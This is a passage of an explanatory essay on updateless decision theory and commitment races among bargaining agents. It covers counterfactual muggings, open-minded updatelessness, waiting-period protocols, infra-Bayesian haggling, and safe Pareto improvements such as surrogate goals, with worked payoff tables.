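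Alice might add a procedure that decides whether to respond to the dare using her present or earlier beliefs. If this procedure uses the dare, it will choose her present beliefs, because they save her from the crash. If it ignores the dare, it is an updateless procedure that she could have run in advance. The same is true of any further procedure she adds. A procedure that used some facts and ignored others would be partly updateless, and she would have had to choose in advance which facts it could use.

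A reader of Soto's post suggested several safeguards that software might use against harmful information. Soto thought they all amounted to mental sandboxes, in which an isolated copy of the agent would examine each fact and pass on only those that were safe to use.

But what the copy passes on depends on what it has seen. If Alice's copy tells her when the opponent has yielded but says nothing when the opponent has dared, she can infer a dare from the silence. If the copy says nothing in either case, she gets no benefit from its looking. Soto adds that the copy itself may react to harmful information, even if it never tells the rest of the agent.

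### When an agent can foresee how a fact will matter

In a footnote, Soto describes an exception. If an agent could foresee every situation in which a fact would help or hurt it, it could use the fact only where it helps. For example, suppose you know that the digit of pi will matter only in the mugging and in a television quiz that pays $200 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even.

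You can plan to calculate the digit for the quiz but pay in the mugging whatever the result. For an agent that is sure to face both, the policies compare like this, using a $200 prize added here for illustration:

| Policy | Mugging | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the digit in both | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Use it in neither, and guess in the quiz | $450 | $100 | $550 |
| Use it only in the quiz | $450 | $200 | $650 |

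The selective policy is the best by a clear margin. Soto suggests two ways to carry it out. The agent could commit to calculating the digit only when the quiz host asks and forgetting it right afterwards. Or it could first commit to accepting the mugging and then learn the digit immediately.

Real agents rarely know enough to plan like this. They usually can't list the situations they will face, and they may not know what information they could find or what else it would lead them to think of. Still, the exception shows that facts cause trouble when the agent hasn't foreseen where they will matter, so an agent that understands its environment well can safely learn much more than one that doesn't.

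### What remains to be chosen

An agent that follows functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, chooses as though it were setting the output of its calculation wherever anyone runs or predicts that calculation. This explains why Alice's policy can influence a predictor. But Soto points out that the theory needs a prior about how one calculation affects others, and that this prior comes from a single moment. If the prior at that moment favours committing without further thought, the agent will do so, and it can therefore be caught in a commitment race like any other agent.

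Demski had already tried to separate the beliefs used to choose a policy from the beliefs used to carry it out. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent uses the beliefs from a short run to choose a policy for using whatever a longer run finds out. In the mugging with the digit of pi, the short run hasn't found the digit, so the agent can choose to pay. The longer run finds the digit, and the agent can use it elsewhere.

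The method works only if the short run is the right length for the problem. If the run is too short, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs that are little better than noise. If it is too long, the agent may already know the digit or have worked out its opponent's move. Demski thought the method handled several standard problems but didn't expect it to give the insight that a real solution would.

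Soto and Demski later used logical inductors to build a framework in which agents keep learning as they reason. They had some ideas for combining the benefits of learning with those of commitment, but Soto reports that the work made the trade-off look even more fundamental. What exactly the agent should update on remained what he calls a free parameter, something the theory requires but doesn't determine.

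With three facts, an agent can choose among eight sets of facts to update on, and with twenty, among more than a million. A real agent can't list all the facts it might learn, so it would need a program to decide which ones to accept. Soto's example is a program that rejects anything containing the word "dare". The agent can easily predict what this program will do, but it is too crude to be much use. A program that runs a copy of the agent's full reasoning would judge each fact better, but the agent couldn't foresee what it would accept.

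Researchers who favour updatelessness disagree about when an agent should stop learning. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, reports discussing the question with many of them for a week. On the most extreme view, an agent should keep the commitments it would have made before it existed, because its creators may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. Those commitments would rest only on what pure reason can reveal about the universe. Wyeth objects even more strongly to freezing an agent's beliefs about mathematics, because an early mathematical error might then make it follow a bad strategy forever.

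Wyeth prefers a more conventional approach, in which the agent chooses a policy using everything it currently knows and commits to it from then on. An agent that does this after years of learning is much better placed than one that follows its earliest beliefs. But Wyeth acknowledges that an agent free to modify itself might start doing so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, so someone still has to decide when it may begin.

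### Whether a broad prior would help

Another possibility is to give the agent a prior broad enough to cover everything it might later learn. The hope is that the best policy under that prior would respond sensibly to each discovery. Demski tests this idea in the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024), using the example of a machine that doesn't know whether it should value rainbows or puppies.

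The machine gives a probability of one half each to "I should value rainbows" and "I should value puppies", and it will see evidence that settles the question. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if it should value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it should value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The best policy is to follow the evidence, so the machine behaves as though it were learning what to value.

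Demski then supposes that each possible set of values also covers what the machine would have made in the other case. If rainbows are valuable, for instance, then so are the rainbows it would have made had the evidence favoured puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". They change the value of each policy as follows:

| Policy | Values cover only the actual case | Values cover both cases |
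|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence favours | 0 | 95 |

With the nosy hypotheses, the machine does best by always making rainbows. It can see and fully believe evidence that it should value puppies, and still make rainbows. An updateful machine would follow the evidence in this example if it cared only about what it made in the actual case. For the updateless machine, a broader prior doesn't necessarily help, because the prior may contain hypotheses that stop the machine from acting on what it learns.

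One reader asked whether the nosy hypotheses make sense at all, and Demski replied that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. Another reader pointed out that strange hypotheses could pull an agent in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Demski accepted that the original claim, that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, was too strong. But Demski still expected that imaginary possibilities would often influence such an agent more than what it knew about its own situation, unless someone designed the prior to avoid the problem.

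### Whether an updateless agent has reason to avoid information

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared of learning. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, except perhaps when somebody specifically punishes it for knowing something. It can learn a fact and still respond as its past self would have wanted. On this view, updatelessness protects an agent from harm from information.

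Soto agreed and said that "scared" was a caricature. He restated the problem as whether to let future actions depend on future information. Yudkowsky's point therefore corrects the claim that information is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't give a rule for choosing which facts to respond to.

Yudkowsky's reply is most convincing for an agent that already knows which policy is best by its prior. A real agent has to work this out, which requires thinking about how its opponents would respond. Demski's observation that thinking is a kind of updating then applies to the search for a policy. The agent can keep judging policies by its old probabilities while it searches, but it can't consider every policy, so it still has to decide when to stop, which is the question it started with.

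Another reader proposed designing agents so that no information could harm them. Whenever such an agent found that some information had negative value, it would change its policy to handle that information better. Soto replied that this is equivalent to designing an agent that never gains from being able to make commitments, and that he was fairly sure only a completely updateless agent has this property. Such an agent would be stuck with its original prior, however bad it turned out to be.

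Even a completely updateless agent may want to change how it decides. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time and sketch some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, a reader described a possible counterexample. A person who programs an AI system to act in a certain way decides much as other people do. If the system faces the same choice a thousand years later, its decision may instead resemble those of other superintelligences. The programmer may therefore not want to leave the choice to the system, even if both are updateless. Demski replied that any result of this kind needs assumptions, and that one could rule out this case by assuming that the earlier and later decisions are related to other agents' decisions in the same way.

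### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One reader suggested the simple rule that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay in the original counterfactual mugging, where the coin's result is an observation. It would refuse to pay if the mugging used a digit of pi instead of a coin, but the reader thought such cases were probably rare and accepted the loss.

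Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we can't cleanly separate truths that depend only on meaning or logic from truths that depend on the world. The reader replied that we could draw the line well enough from an agent's design. If observations reach the agent through a specific channel, anything it works out internally counts as a calculation. This is a good answer for most practical purposes, and Soto was willing to assume that capable agents would agree on where to draw the line.

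His stronger objection was that other agents may not follow the rule. Suppose Alice updates on everything she calculates, and her opponent has committed to daring without thinking about her. She works out that it has committed and yields, so she gets −1 and it gets 0. An opponent that foresees this has a reason to commit to daring too. Alice could safely follow the rule if nearly all agents followed it and had reliable ways to cooperate, but her safety would then depend on what they do.

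The reader asked for a realistic bargain in which ignoring one's own calculations would be useful, and suspected that doing so would more often lead to terrible decisions. This is a fair challenge. Soto's bargaining example, in which an agent commits to aggression because it is afraid to think further, illustrates the danger of ignoring calculations better than the benefit. The rule is a reasonable default for an agent that cares more about avoiding disasters than about winning every contest, though the agent will lose some contests to opponents who commit without thinking.

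Demski's position in 2019 was similar, though less settled. It still seemed wise to Demski to be updateless about observations but not about logic. However, Demski was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently and suspected that there is no clean division between them.

### Fixed algorithms and random choices

If both agents are computer programs, the outcome may be fixed before either runs. One reader therefore argued that updateless agents can't race, because as they think, they only discover what their decisions were always going to be, and an agent that finishes sooner hasn't decided first.

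Soto accepted that there is already a fact about what each program will do, but neither program knows it while running. Each may have beliefs about how its own reasoning affects the other's. If Alice believes her opponent's choice has nothing to do with hers, she has no reason to hurry. But if she believes her opponent is working out how she will decide, she may see an advantage in stopping before she has thought about its reply. A designer faces a similar choice between building a program that commits after little thought and one that thinks for longer.

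The same reader wondered how two agents could model each other without an endless calculation. Exact simulation would have this problem, but rough guesses don't, and an agent can see a reason to commit as soon as it thinks its opponent is guessing better than chance.

Another reader argued that an agent can avoid being predicted by choosing randomly. Even a far more powerful opponent can't predict a choice that depends on quantum randomness. An agent could also base its choice on obscure details of its past that would be expensive for others to simulate. In the original counterfactual mugging, someone who convinced the other party that they would pay, but kept the $100 whenever the coin landed heads, would average $500 instead of $450. The reader imagined both sides spending money to simulate each other, and gave the advantage to the one deciding whether to pay.

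In bargaining, an agent usually wants its opponent to know at least the odds of how it will act. When Alice resists a committed darer just over 5% of the time, she deters an opponent because it knows those odds, even though it can't predict whether she will resist.

If Alice hides the odds too, her opponent has to rely on its own prior about agents like her. An opponent that thinks she is unlikely to dare will dare, whatever her real odds are. Choosing randomly can stop others from predicting exactly what an agent will do, but the agent still has to choose the odds before it knows whom it will face.

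### Every prior and likely priors

Most of Soto's premises still hold despite these objections. Letting an action depend on a fact can both help and harm an agent, and whether the agent expects a net benefit depends on its prior. Thinking about an opponent provides information, but Yudkowsky is right that this can harm an agent only if its choice of action or policy depends on the result. The agent must still make some of these choices before it has checked whether they are wise, unless it can foresee how each fact will matter. Different priors can lead to different choices, though not necessarily in every game.

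This is enough to show that no rule does best for every prior. A reader commenting on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argued for a similar conclusion. Many games have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies that are best responses to each other. If players aim for different equilibria, the best strategy depends on the opponent, so no player is best against everyone. Demski objected to starting from equilibria, because this assumes that players somehow know which one they are in. But the argument doesn't need equilibria, since a policy that can't tell a rock from a predictor can't do best against both.

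Ordinary learning has a similar limitation. An agent whose prior was that the future would be unlike the past would become more wrong with every observation. People learn successfully despite this because their priors suit the world they live in. Demski makes a related point about agreement between people. We can often treat people as sharing a prior because they have all dealt with the same reality for a long time. If each tried to reason from a state of ignorance instead, they would have no reason to choose the same state.

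It is much harder to show that no rule works well for the priors agents are likely to have, and Soto doesn't claim to have shown it. In the discussion, he says he thinks it highly likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. He also mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, which suggests that updateless policies may not be very hard to compute and may do well in the long run. It assumes that agents don't encounter too much information that is harmful to learn. If that assumption usually holds, "think for a while before committing" could be a good rule for most agents, even though it fails for some priors.

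Alice's choice about whether to investigate stubborn opponents shows how this could work. Committing at once is worth −0.8 to her. Thinking first is worth −0.62 if the chance c that thinking weakens her position is 5%, and −0.96 if c is 90%. Following the rule gains her 0.18 in the favourable case and loses her 0.16 in the unfavourable one, so she should follow it if she thinks favourable cases are at least as common as unfavourable ones.

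Soto worries most about agents that notice the possibility of a race early, while they still have strange opinions about important topics. They might overestimate c and commit before discovering their mistake. He is also pessimistic that superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness. A prior could protect an inexperienced agent by making nearly every commitment look bad until the agent becomes more capable. Wyeth would like to see such a prior, but nobody in these discussions offers a way to construct one.

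Giving agents sensible priors does not fully solve the problem, because c depends partly on what other agents do. When few opponents try to exploit agents that think first, thinking first is safe and more agents can do it. But as more agents think first and adapt to what they find, an opponent has more to gain by committing early. If enough opponents do so, c rises above one half and Alice does better by committing at once.

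## Commitments that can be revised, delayed or lowered

Several proposals are meant to keep some of the leverage of an early commitment while leaving room to correct a poor choice. An agent could revise its policy when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. A group of agents could agree that no commitment is binding until a waiting period has passed. Or an agent could start with a high demand and lower it step by step.

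### Thinking of a possibility for the first time

A prior can leave out a possibility entirely, as well as give it the wrong probability. For instance, a bargainer who has never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can't have planned for an opponent who insists on it. Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that the prior left out. Conditionalisation can't handle awareness growth, because it requires a prior probability for what the agent has learned, and the agent had none.

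*Open-minded updatelessness* describes two ways an updateless agent could respond when it thinks of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps following its policy as though it hadn't. An open-minded agent works out what its original prior should have been, had it been able to conceive of everything it can now. It then switches to the policy that is best by this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

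Suppose Alice at first conceives only of ordinary opponents. She commits to daring no matter what her opponent does, and expects to get 0. Then she sees her opponent dare, which her prior ruled out, and first realizes that some opponents are stubborn. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she should have given to stubborn opponents from the start, and yields if p is above the usual threshold of 1/10.

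If Alice updated on the dare, she would yield for any value of p. But if she is open-minded and settles on p = 0.05, she dares back and crashes, even though she can tell that her opponent is stubborn. She can tell because an ordinary opponent would have foreseen her policy and yielded.

### How an opponent can exploit open-mindedness

At p = 0.3, Alice yields once she has thought of stubborn opponents. An ordinary opponent can foresee this too, so it dares, knowing that the dare will make her think of stubborn opponents and yield. She then gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the same opponent would have yielded and she would have got 0.

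Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable when an adversary does best by expanding the agent's awareness, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have done under its earlier policy. In their example, Alice can avoid this only by daring whatever happens. But when p is above 1/10, the best policy under the revised prior is to yield to a dare, so no agent can meet both requirements. Alice can't respond differently to the two kinds of opponent because she sees the same dare from both.

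Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each requirement. Under the ex ante optimal version, an agent always adopts the policy that is best under its revised prior. Under the unexploitable version, the agent does the same unless revising would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy it accepted before its awareness grew. In Chicken, an agent of this second kind acts just like a closed-minded agent, but it can still revise its policy after a discovery if no opponent could have benefited from prompting that discovery.

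Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version, which does better on average at p = 0.3. Being exploited lowers Alice's payoff by 1 unit against 70% of opponents, or 0.7 on average, while yielding raises it by 9 units against the other 30%, or 2.7 on average.

Their example includes only policies that always dare back or always yield. If Alice can choose at random, as under Yudkowsky's policy, the conflict between the two requirements shrinks. An ordinary opponent gets −1 by yielding, so Alice can deter it by daring back just over 10% of the time. The table adds this option.

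| Alice's response once she has thought of stubborn opponents | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a stubborn opponent | Average if p = 0.3 | Average if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare back | 0 | −10 | −3 | −6 |
| Always yield | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare back just over 10% of the time | 0 | −1.9 | −0.57 | −1.14 |

At p = 0.3, the random policy is the best of the three, and an ordinary opponent no longer gains by daring. Alice's policy can therefore be both optimal and immune to exploitation. These two goals conflict again when p is above about 0.53, because stubborn opponents are so common that even occasional resistance reduces her payoff too much.

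The same reasoning applies to standards of fairness. Suppose Alice is the party who can receive at most 50 units in the earlier bargain, and she knows only the Nash solution, which gives her 50. Her opponent demands 66.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, which would leave her 33.3. Let k be the share of opponents who sincerely hold that standard and will accept nothing less. If Alice always insists on 50, her expected payoff is 50(1 − k). If she accepts 33.3 whenever an opponent invokes the standard, every opponent who foresees this will invoke it, and she gets 33.3. Always accepting is better than always insisting if k is above one third. Refusing just over a quarter of such demands is better than either if k is below two thirds.

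### Choosing the revised prior

The result now depends on how Alice chooses p. *Open-minded updatelessness* doesn't settle this but gives two examples. If she followed the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility, she would set p at one half. More realistically, she could think about the evolutionary processes that might have shaped her opponents' reasoning, and estimate how often those processes produce stubborn opponents.

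Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent who thinks of a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. For example, if Alice thought cautious opponents were three times as common as reckless ones, she should still think so after she thinks of stubborn ones. But the rule doesn't specify how much probability to give the new possibility, which is what she most needs to know. Some philosophers also object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

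Bargaining adds another difficulty, because the other party may have raised the new possibility for its own benefit. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), an economics paper, gives this as a reason to doubt reverse Bayesianism in strategic settings. In its model, a party that learns of new types of counterpart must give at least some of them positive probability, but it may rule out the most extreme ones. For example, a buyer who hears a supplier mention a very costly production problem may take moderate cost overruns seriously but still rule out the worst case.

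Kokotajlo objected that open-minded agents could still end up in a commitment race, because they would compete to surprise each other. One agent could commit to a threat so strange that its target had never imagined it. The target would then add such threats to its prior and might find that giving in was the best policy.

The proposal's defenders replied that the target would also have wanted to give in if it had thought of such threats from the start, so being surprised by them leaves it no worse off. They added that others can gain only by telling it things it would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo also thought it plausible that a revised prior is harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, since a tactic the target has already thought of doesn't change its prior.

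The defenders' reply is convincing if awareness growth gives Alice a better prior. But an opponent that can choose what she thinks of might give her a worse one. For example, it could draw her attention to stubborn opponents without letting her discover that nearly all of them are easy to recognise. She would then be right that such opponents exist but would yield too often.

Alice could protect herself by reserving some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. If she assigned more than 10% probability to unforeseen situations where daring leads to a crash, she would rather yield from the outset than always dare. Defenders of open-mindedness agree that such a reserve could prevent some bad commitments. But Alice would still have to decide what to do when she later thought of a specific possibility.

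### Whether open-mindedness avoids the trade-off

Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to explore which partial commitments look safest, given what the agent currently knows about bargaining. He concludes that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and leverage.

According to a reply in the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an agent may know of specific reasons why staying open-minded could be harmful, such as other agents who would punish it. If it gives these reasons enough weight, open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend that it stop revising. If it knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded is harmful, so it seems reasonable to continue.

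This is a good defence of open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies, but the agent still has to decide when to stop revising. An agent that understands commitment races already knows that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and therefore more credible, which is a reason to stop. Macé and colleagues mention this reason and add that an agent might close its mind to save computation, or to avoid acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. The agent has to weigh these reasons against the value of discoveries it can't yet describe, so its decision again depends on its prior.

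Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) starts from a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Someone asks you for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have given you $10,000 for each payment if the coin had landed the other way. An ordinary updateless agent pays forever. Demski suggests that an agent could instead judge its policies by a prior that lags behind the evidence but eventually takes in every fact, so that it pays for a while and then stops. The main argument for this is that we are still working out which prior we endorse, and shouldn't commit to a guess before we know. In a toy calculation, you have $500 and will face five requests. If you maximise the product of your final wealth under the two results of the toss, you pay twice. Soto objected that updating on which beliefs you endorse isn't guaranteed to be safe, because another agent could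 punish that too. Demski was willing to assume this problem away to get clear results, as long as the resulting theory still handled such cases fairly sensibly.

These proposals all rely on the agent following the policy that is best under its revised prior. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues that intending to do something doesn't by itself bind one's later self or oblige that self to follow through. On this view, Alice at the moment of choice is a separate decision-maker with her own evidence, and her earlier self can count on her to stand firm only if it had a real way to bind her. An outside body that recorded and enforced commitments could provide one, and could also make every party wait.

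### A waiting period before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol is named after a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window but gets a last chance to catch it as it flies back. Agents register their commitments with a shared body, such as a blockchain network or a powerful international institution, which records when each one arrived. Every commitment stays provisional for the same fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it reveals that decision afterwards. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own period ends later than the other's.

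Suppose the period is one minute. Alice registers a commitment to dare, and a second later, before seeing hers, Bob registers the same commitment. If both commitments were binding immediately, Alice and Bob would crash. Under the protocol, Bob's period ends after Alice's, so he can file a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice can't make her decision depend on his, and she files a decision to keep her commitment. She dares and he yields, so she gets 0 and he gets −1, instead of −10 each.

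Bob never does worse with this conditional decision than by daring unconditionally, as long as Alice's decision doesn't depend on his. If she withdraws and yields, he gets 0 with either decision. If she keeps her commitment, the conditional decision gets him −1 instead of −10.

In Chicken, players could achieve the same result by simply committing to yield if they register second. In a more complicated dispute, the parties may not know in advance which commitments would conflict with theirs. The waiting period lets them check the actual commitments for conflicts before any become final.

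A waiting period can create new races, and most of the protocol's rules are meant to prevent them. If agents could end the period early, each would hurry to do so, so its length is fixed. An agent could also try to become credible early by revealing its final decision, so anyone who learns the decision before the deadline may cancel the commitment. Agents might still rush to file their sealed decisions, since filing quickly suggests that they don't intend to withdraw. A further rule could forbid filing too soon after registration. Agents would still race to register first, but their speed after that would no longer matter.

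The first agreement may be a poor one because the parties chose their commitments quickly. In the protocol's version of Chicken, a driver gets 10 for winning, −20 for yielding and −100 for crashing. If Alice registers first, she gets 10 and Bob gets −20. Bob then thinks of a better deal in which they both stop, he publicly declares her the braver driver, and he pays her 1 unit. She would get 11 and he would get −1.

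Alice will give up her privileged position only if she is sure that Bob will keep his side of the bargain, but his new commitment becomes final after hers. An extra rule lets Bob offer her the right to make her decision depend on his later one. She can refuse this offer, which protects her advantage but also lets her hold out for a larger payment. If she holds out too long, Bob may not have time to make another offer, so the protocol may also need a deadline for offers.

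The greatest weakness is that Alice can still estimate what Bob is likely to file, even though the seal hides what he has filed. With the usual payoffs, she should withdraw if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he has filed an unconditional decision to dare. He therefore gains if she expects him never to back down, and he might dare unconditionally in some disputes to build that reputation. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also remove the benefits of a good reputation. If Alice and Bob can predict each other's policies, their race continues in logical time, regardless of the registry's clock.

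Agents might also avoid the protocol by making their commitments elsewhere. For example, an agent could announce a decision publicly and pay a reliable third party to seal and file it. Nobody else could prove what the third party had filed, so nobody could cancel the commitment, but others might still believe the announcement. The protocol therefore works only if commitments outside it are harder to make or less credible. Its users could punish those who commit elsewhere, though each would prefer to let others do the punishing. They could probably agree more easily on such a system before they know which of them would do better without it.

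### Starting high and conceding

In Kosoy's model, infra-Bayesian haggling, learning agents play the same game repeatedly and gradually lower their demands. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the other side's behaviour completely unspecified. The agent judges a policy by the worst result the hypothesis allows, so each hypothesis implies a minimum payoff.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), written under Kosoy's guidance, sets out the procedure. The agent finds all the hypotheses that fit its experience so far and keeps those under which it can expect the highest payoff. It picks one of these at random, weighted by its prior, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. When an observation contradicts the hypothesis, the agent starts again with the remaining ones. The payoff it expects under its current hypothesis is in effect its demand, which falls as the agent rules out its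 more optimistic hypotheses.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent first assumes that it can defect while the other always cooperates. Both defect and find that they were wrong. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, such as that the other will usually cooperate in return for occasional cooperation. If their demands fall at about the same speed, the agents should eventually reach mutual cooperation.

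Even when their demands are compatible, the agents have to coordinate. Many of their hypotheses work like passwords. For example, an agent may suppose that if it plays a certain sequence of moves, the other will cooperate from then on. If both finish their sequences at the same time, each sees its hypothesis confirmed, and they keep cooperating. The agents may need to try many passwords of different lengths before this happens, and they may discard some good ones by accident.

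Haggling avoids some of the difficulties with fairness-based policies. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, share a prior, or know each other's payoffs. Each agent tries different demands and learns which ones the other will tolerate.

### When haggling is efficient

In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy says that haggling agents should find the efficient outcome if a game has only one, as in the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together. If two players want different outcomes, haggling should be efficient when they take about the same time to lower their demands from the highest to the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other does.

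If two agents concede at very different speeds, one may take its guaranteed payoff while the other plays a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both then defect. In Chicken, one yields and gets −1 while the other dares and gets 0. That outcome is efficient, but an early commitment would have produced the same lopsided result.

With more than two players, haggling can be inefficient even if the players are identical. A coalition can lock in its strategy as soon as its members can guarantee what each of them demands, whatever the others do. The remaining players then keep lowering their demands. But two players might lock in their demands when a different outcome would have helped the third without making the first two worse off.

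In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kosoy expects identical agents to cooperate. If two players lower their demands at the same speed and the third is much slower, those two may settle on cooperating while the third defects. If all three have very different speeds, they may all defect.

These predictions assume that agents can recover from their mistakes. If an opponent responds to a single defection by defecting forever, testing an optimistic hypothesis once would rule out any later cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* therefore considers only hypotheses under which the agent can always return to the starting position. With this restriction, it proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least as much in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees. In Chicken, such an agent should eventually get at least −1 per round, but it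 may crash many times first. The method is therefore a poor fit for a single dispute where one clash could be disastrous.

Kosoy hopes to extend the idea to single encounters between agents that can read each other's programs. An agent could look for a proof that it can secure its best outcome, then move on to less ambitious outcomes as it uses stronger methods of proof. It would lower its demands in logical time, without fighting any real battles.

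The arguments for efficiency remain informal. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy calls the expected result a "haggling equilibrium" and says it is typically efficient for two players. Ordinary equilibria in repeated games give much weaker predictions, because they also include many inefficient outcomes. Kosoy thinks the idea could be important for understanding how agents interact, but says there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture about when learning agents will reach a haggling equilibrium.

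### Choosing how slowly to concede

The division game shows why agents may not want to concede at the same speed. In a simplified version, Alice and Bob each start by demanding all 100 units and lower their demands steadily until they add up to 100. If both come down by 1 unit per round, they agree on 50 each after 50 rounds. If Alice still comes down by 1 unit per round but Bob by only a quarter of a unit, they agree after 80 rounds, with Alice getting 20 and Bob 80.

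Suppose the value of an agreement falls by 1% with each round, which gives them a reason not to concede too slowly. The table shows their payoffs when each can choose to concede either quickly, by 1 unit per round, or slowly, by a quarter of a unit. Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob concedes quickly | Bob concedes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Alice concedes quickly | 30.3, 30.3 | 9.0, 35.8 |
| Alice concedes slowly | 35.8, 9.0 | 6.7, 6.7 |

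Each does better by conceding slowly if the other concedes quickly, and quickly if the other concedes slowly. Kosoy compared this contest to Chicken. If both choose to concede slowly about 71% of the time, neither can gain by changing, but each expects only about 15 units. Each would get twice as much if both conceded quickly.

Committing early to concede slowly therefore has the same appeal as committing early to a high demand, as long as the other party can foresee the commitment and adapt to it. A clash does less harm here, because even two slow bargainers eventually agree. The extreme case is an agent that never lowers its demand, and two such agents never reach an agreement.

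Agents can also learn how fast to concede. Kosoy expects two identical agents that bargain over this choice to both become soft bargainers, who concede quickly. The choice is a form of Chicken in which both agents prefer being soft together to a coin flip over who will be hard. But if one agent lowers its demands more slowly during this choice, it is more likely to end up as the hard bargainer.

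## Lowering the cost of a clash between commitments

The proposals so far are meant to prevent incompatible demands, or to get someone to lower a demand afterwards. Another approach leaves the demands unchanged and reduces the damage when they conflict.

Suppose Alice and Bob have each committed to demanding 60 of the 100 units, so both get nothing. If they had also agreed to receive 20 units each whenever their demands were incompatible, both would be better off. The agreement changes nothing when the demands are compatible, so for any pair of demands, each party does at least as well with it as without it. It is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

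In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the idea for players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each player would tell its representative to play as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can agree on different instructions that are sure to make them all better off, without estimating how the representatives will play. For example, the instructions might rule out some actions or have the representatives value outcomes differently from the players.

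Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of Chicken to explain why it helps if an agreement doesn't depend on estimating who would win. If both players are confident that the other will yield, neither will agree to a coin flip, because each expects to do better without it. Even a player who has doubts may claim to be confident. But both can accept a change that makes them better off regardless of who would have won.

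The same idea applies to the earlier dispute in which two parties demanded 75 and 55 units and then fought. The fight was worth 40 to one and 20 to the other. They had turned down a mock fight worth 60 and 40 because each hoped for a better split. They could instead keep their demands and agree to hold the mock fight only if the demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

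### Redirecting a threat

An agent can make conflict less harmful by giving threateners a harmless target. It deliberately comes to care about something new, called a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post.

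Suppose Bob demands 30 units from Alice and threatens to burn down her warehouse if she refuses. If he burned it, she would lose 100 units and he would lose 10. She gives in 90% of the time, and he always carries out the threat when she refuses. Alice then adopts the surrogate goal of protecting a worthless statue. Bob would lose 9 units by smashing it, and she also gives in to threats against it 90% of the time.

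| Bob's target | Cost to Bob of carrying out the threat | Harm to Alice's original interests | Bob expects | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | 10 | 100 | 26 | −37 |
| The statue | 9 | 0 | 26.1 | −27 |

Bob slightly prefers to threaten the statue, and Alice is better off by 10 on average because she no longer risks her warehouse. But she has to give in as often as before. If she gave in to threats against the statue only 80% of the time, Bob would expect 22.2 from them and would go back to threatening the warehouse. If she gave in more often than before, she would hand over more units.

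DiGiovanni calls a policy like Alice's "concession-equivalent". Under such a policy, the target is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would leave the threatener slightly worse off if carried out. The target's goals can otherwise stay the same, as long as others can trust it to respond this way.

Alice still hands over 27 units on average, whichever target Bob chooses. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges that the method doesn't prevent losses from extortion, and suggests combining it with other defences. Yudkowsky's policy of resisting just often enough to make threats unprofitable is a good candidate. If Alice gives in only 23% of the time, Bob loses on average from threatening either target. But if he has already committed to a threat, she loses about 84 units on average when he threatens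 the warehouse and only about 7 when he threatens the statue. A surrogate goal therefore greatly reduces the losses from resisting an opponent who can't be deterred.

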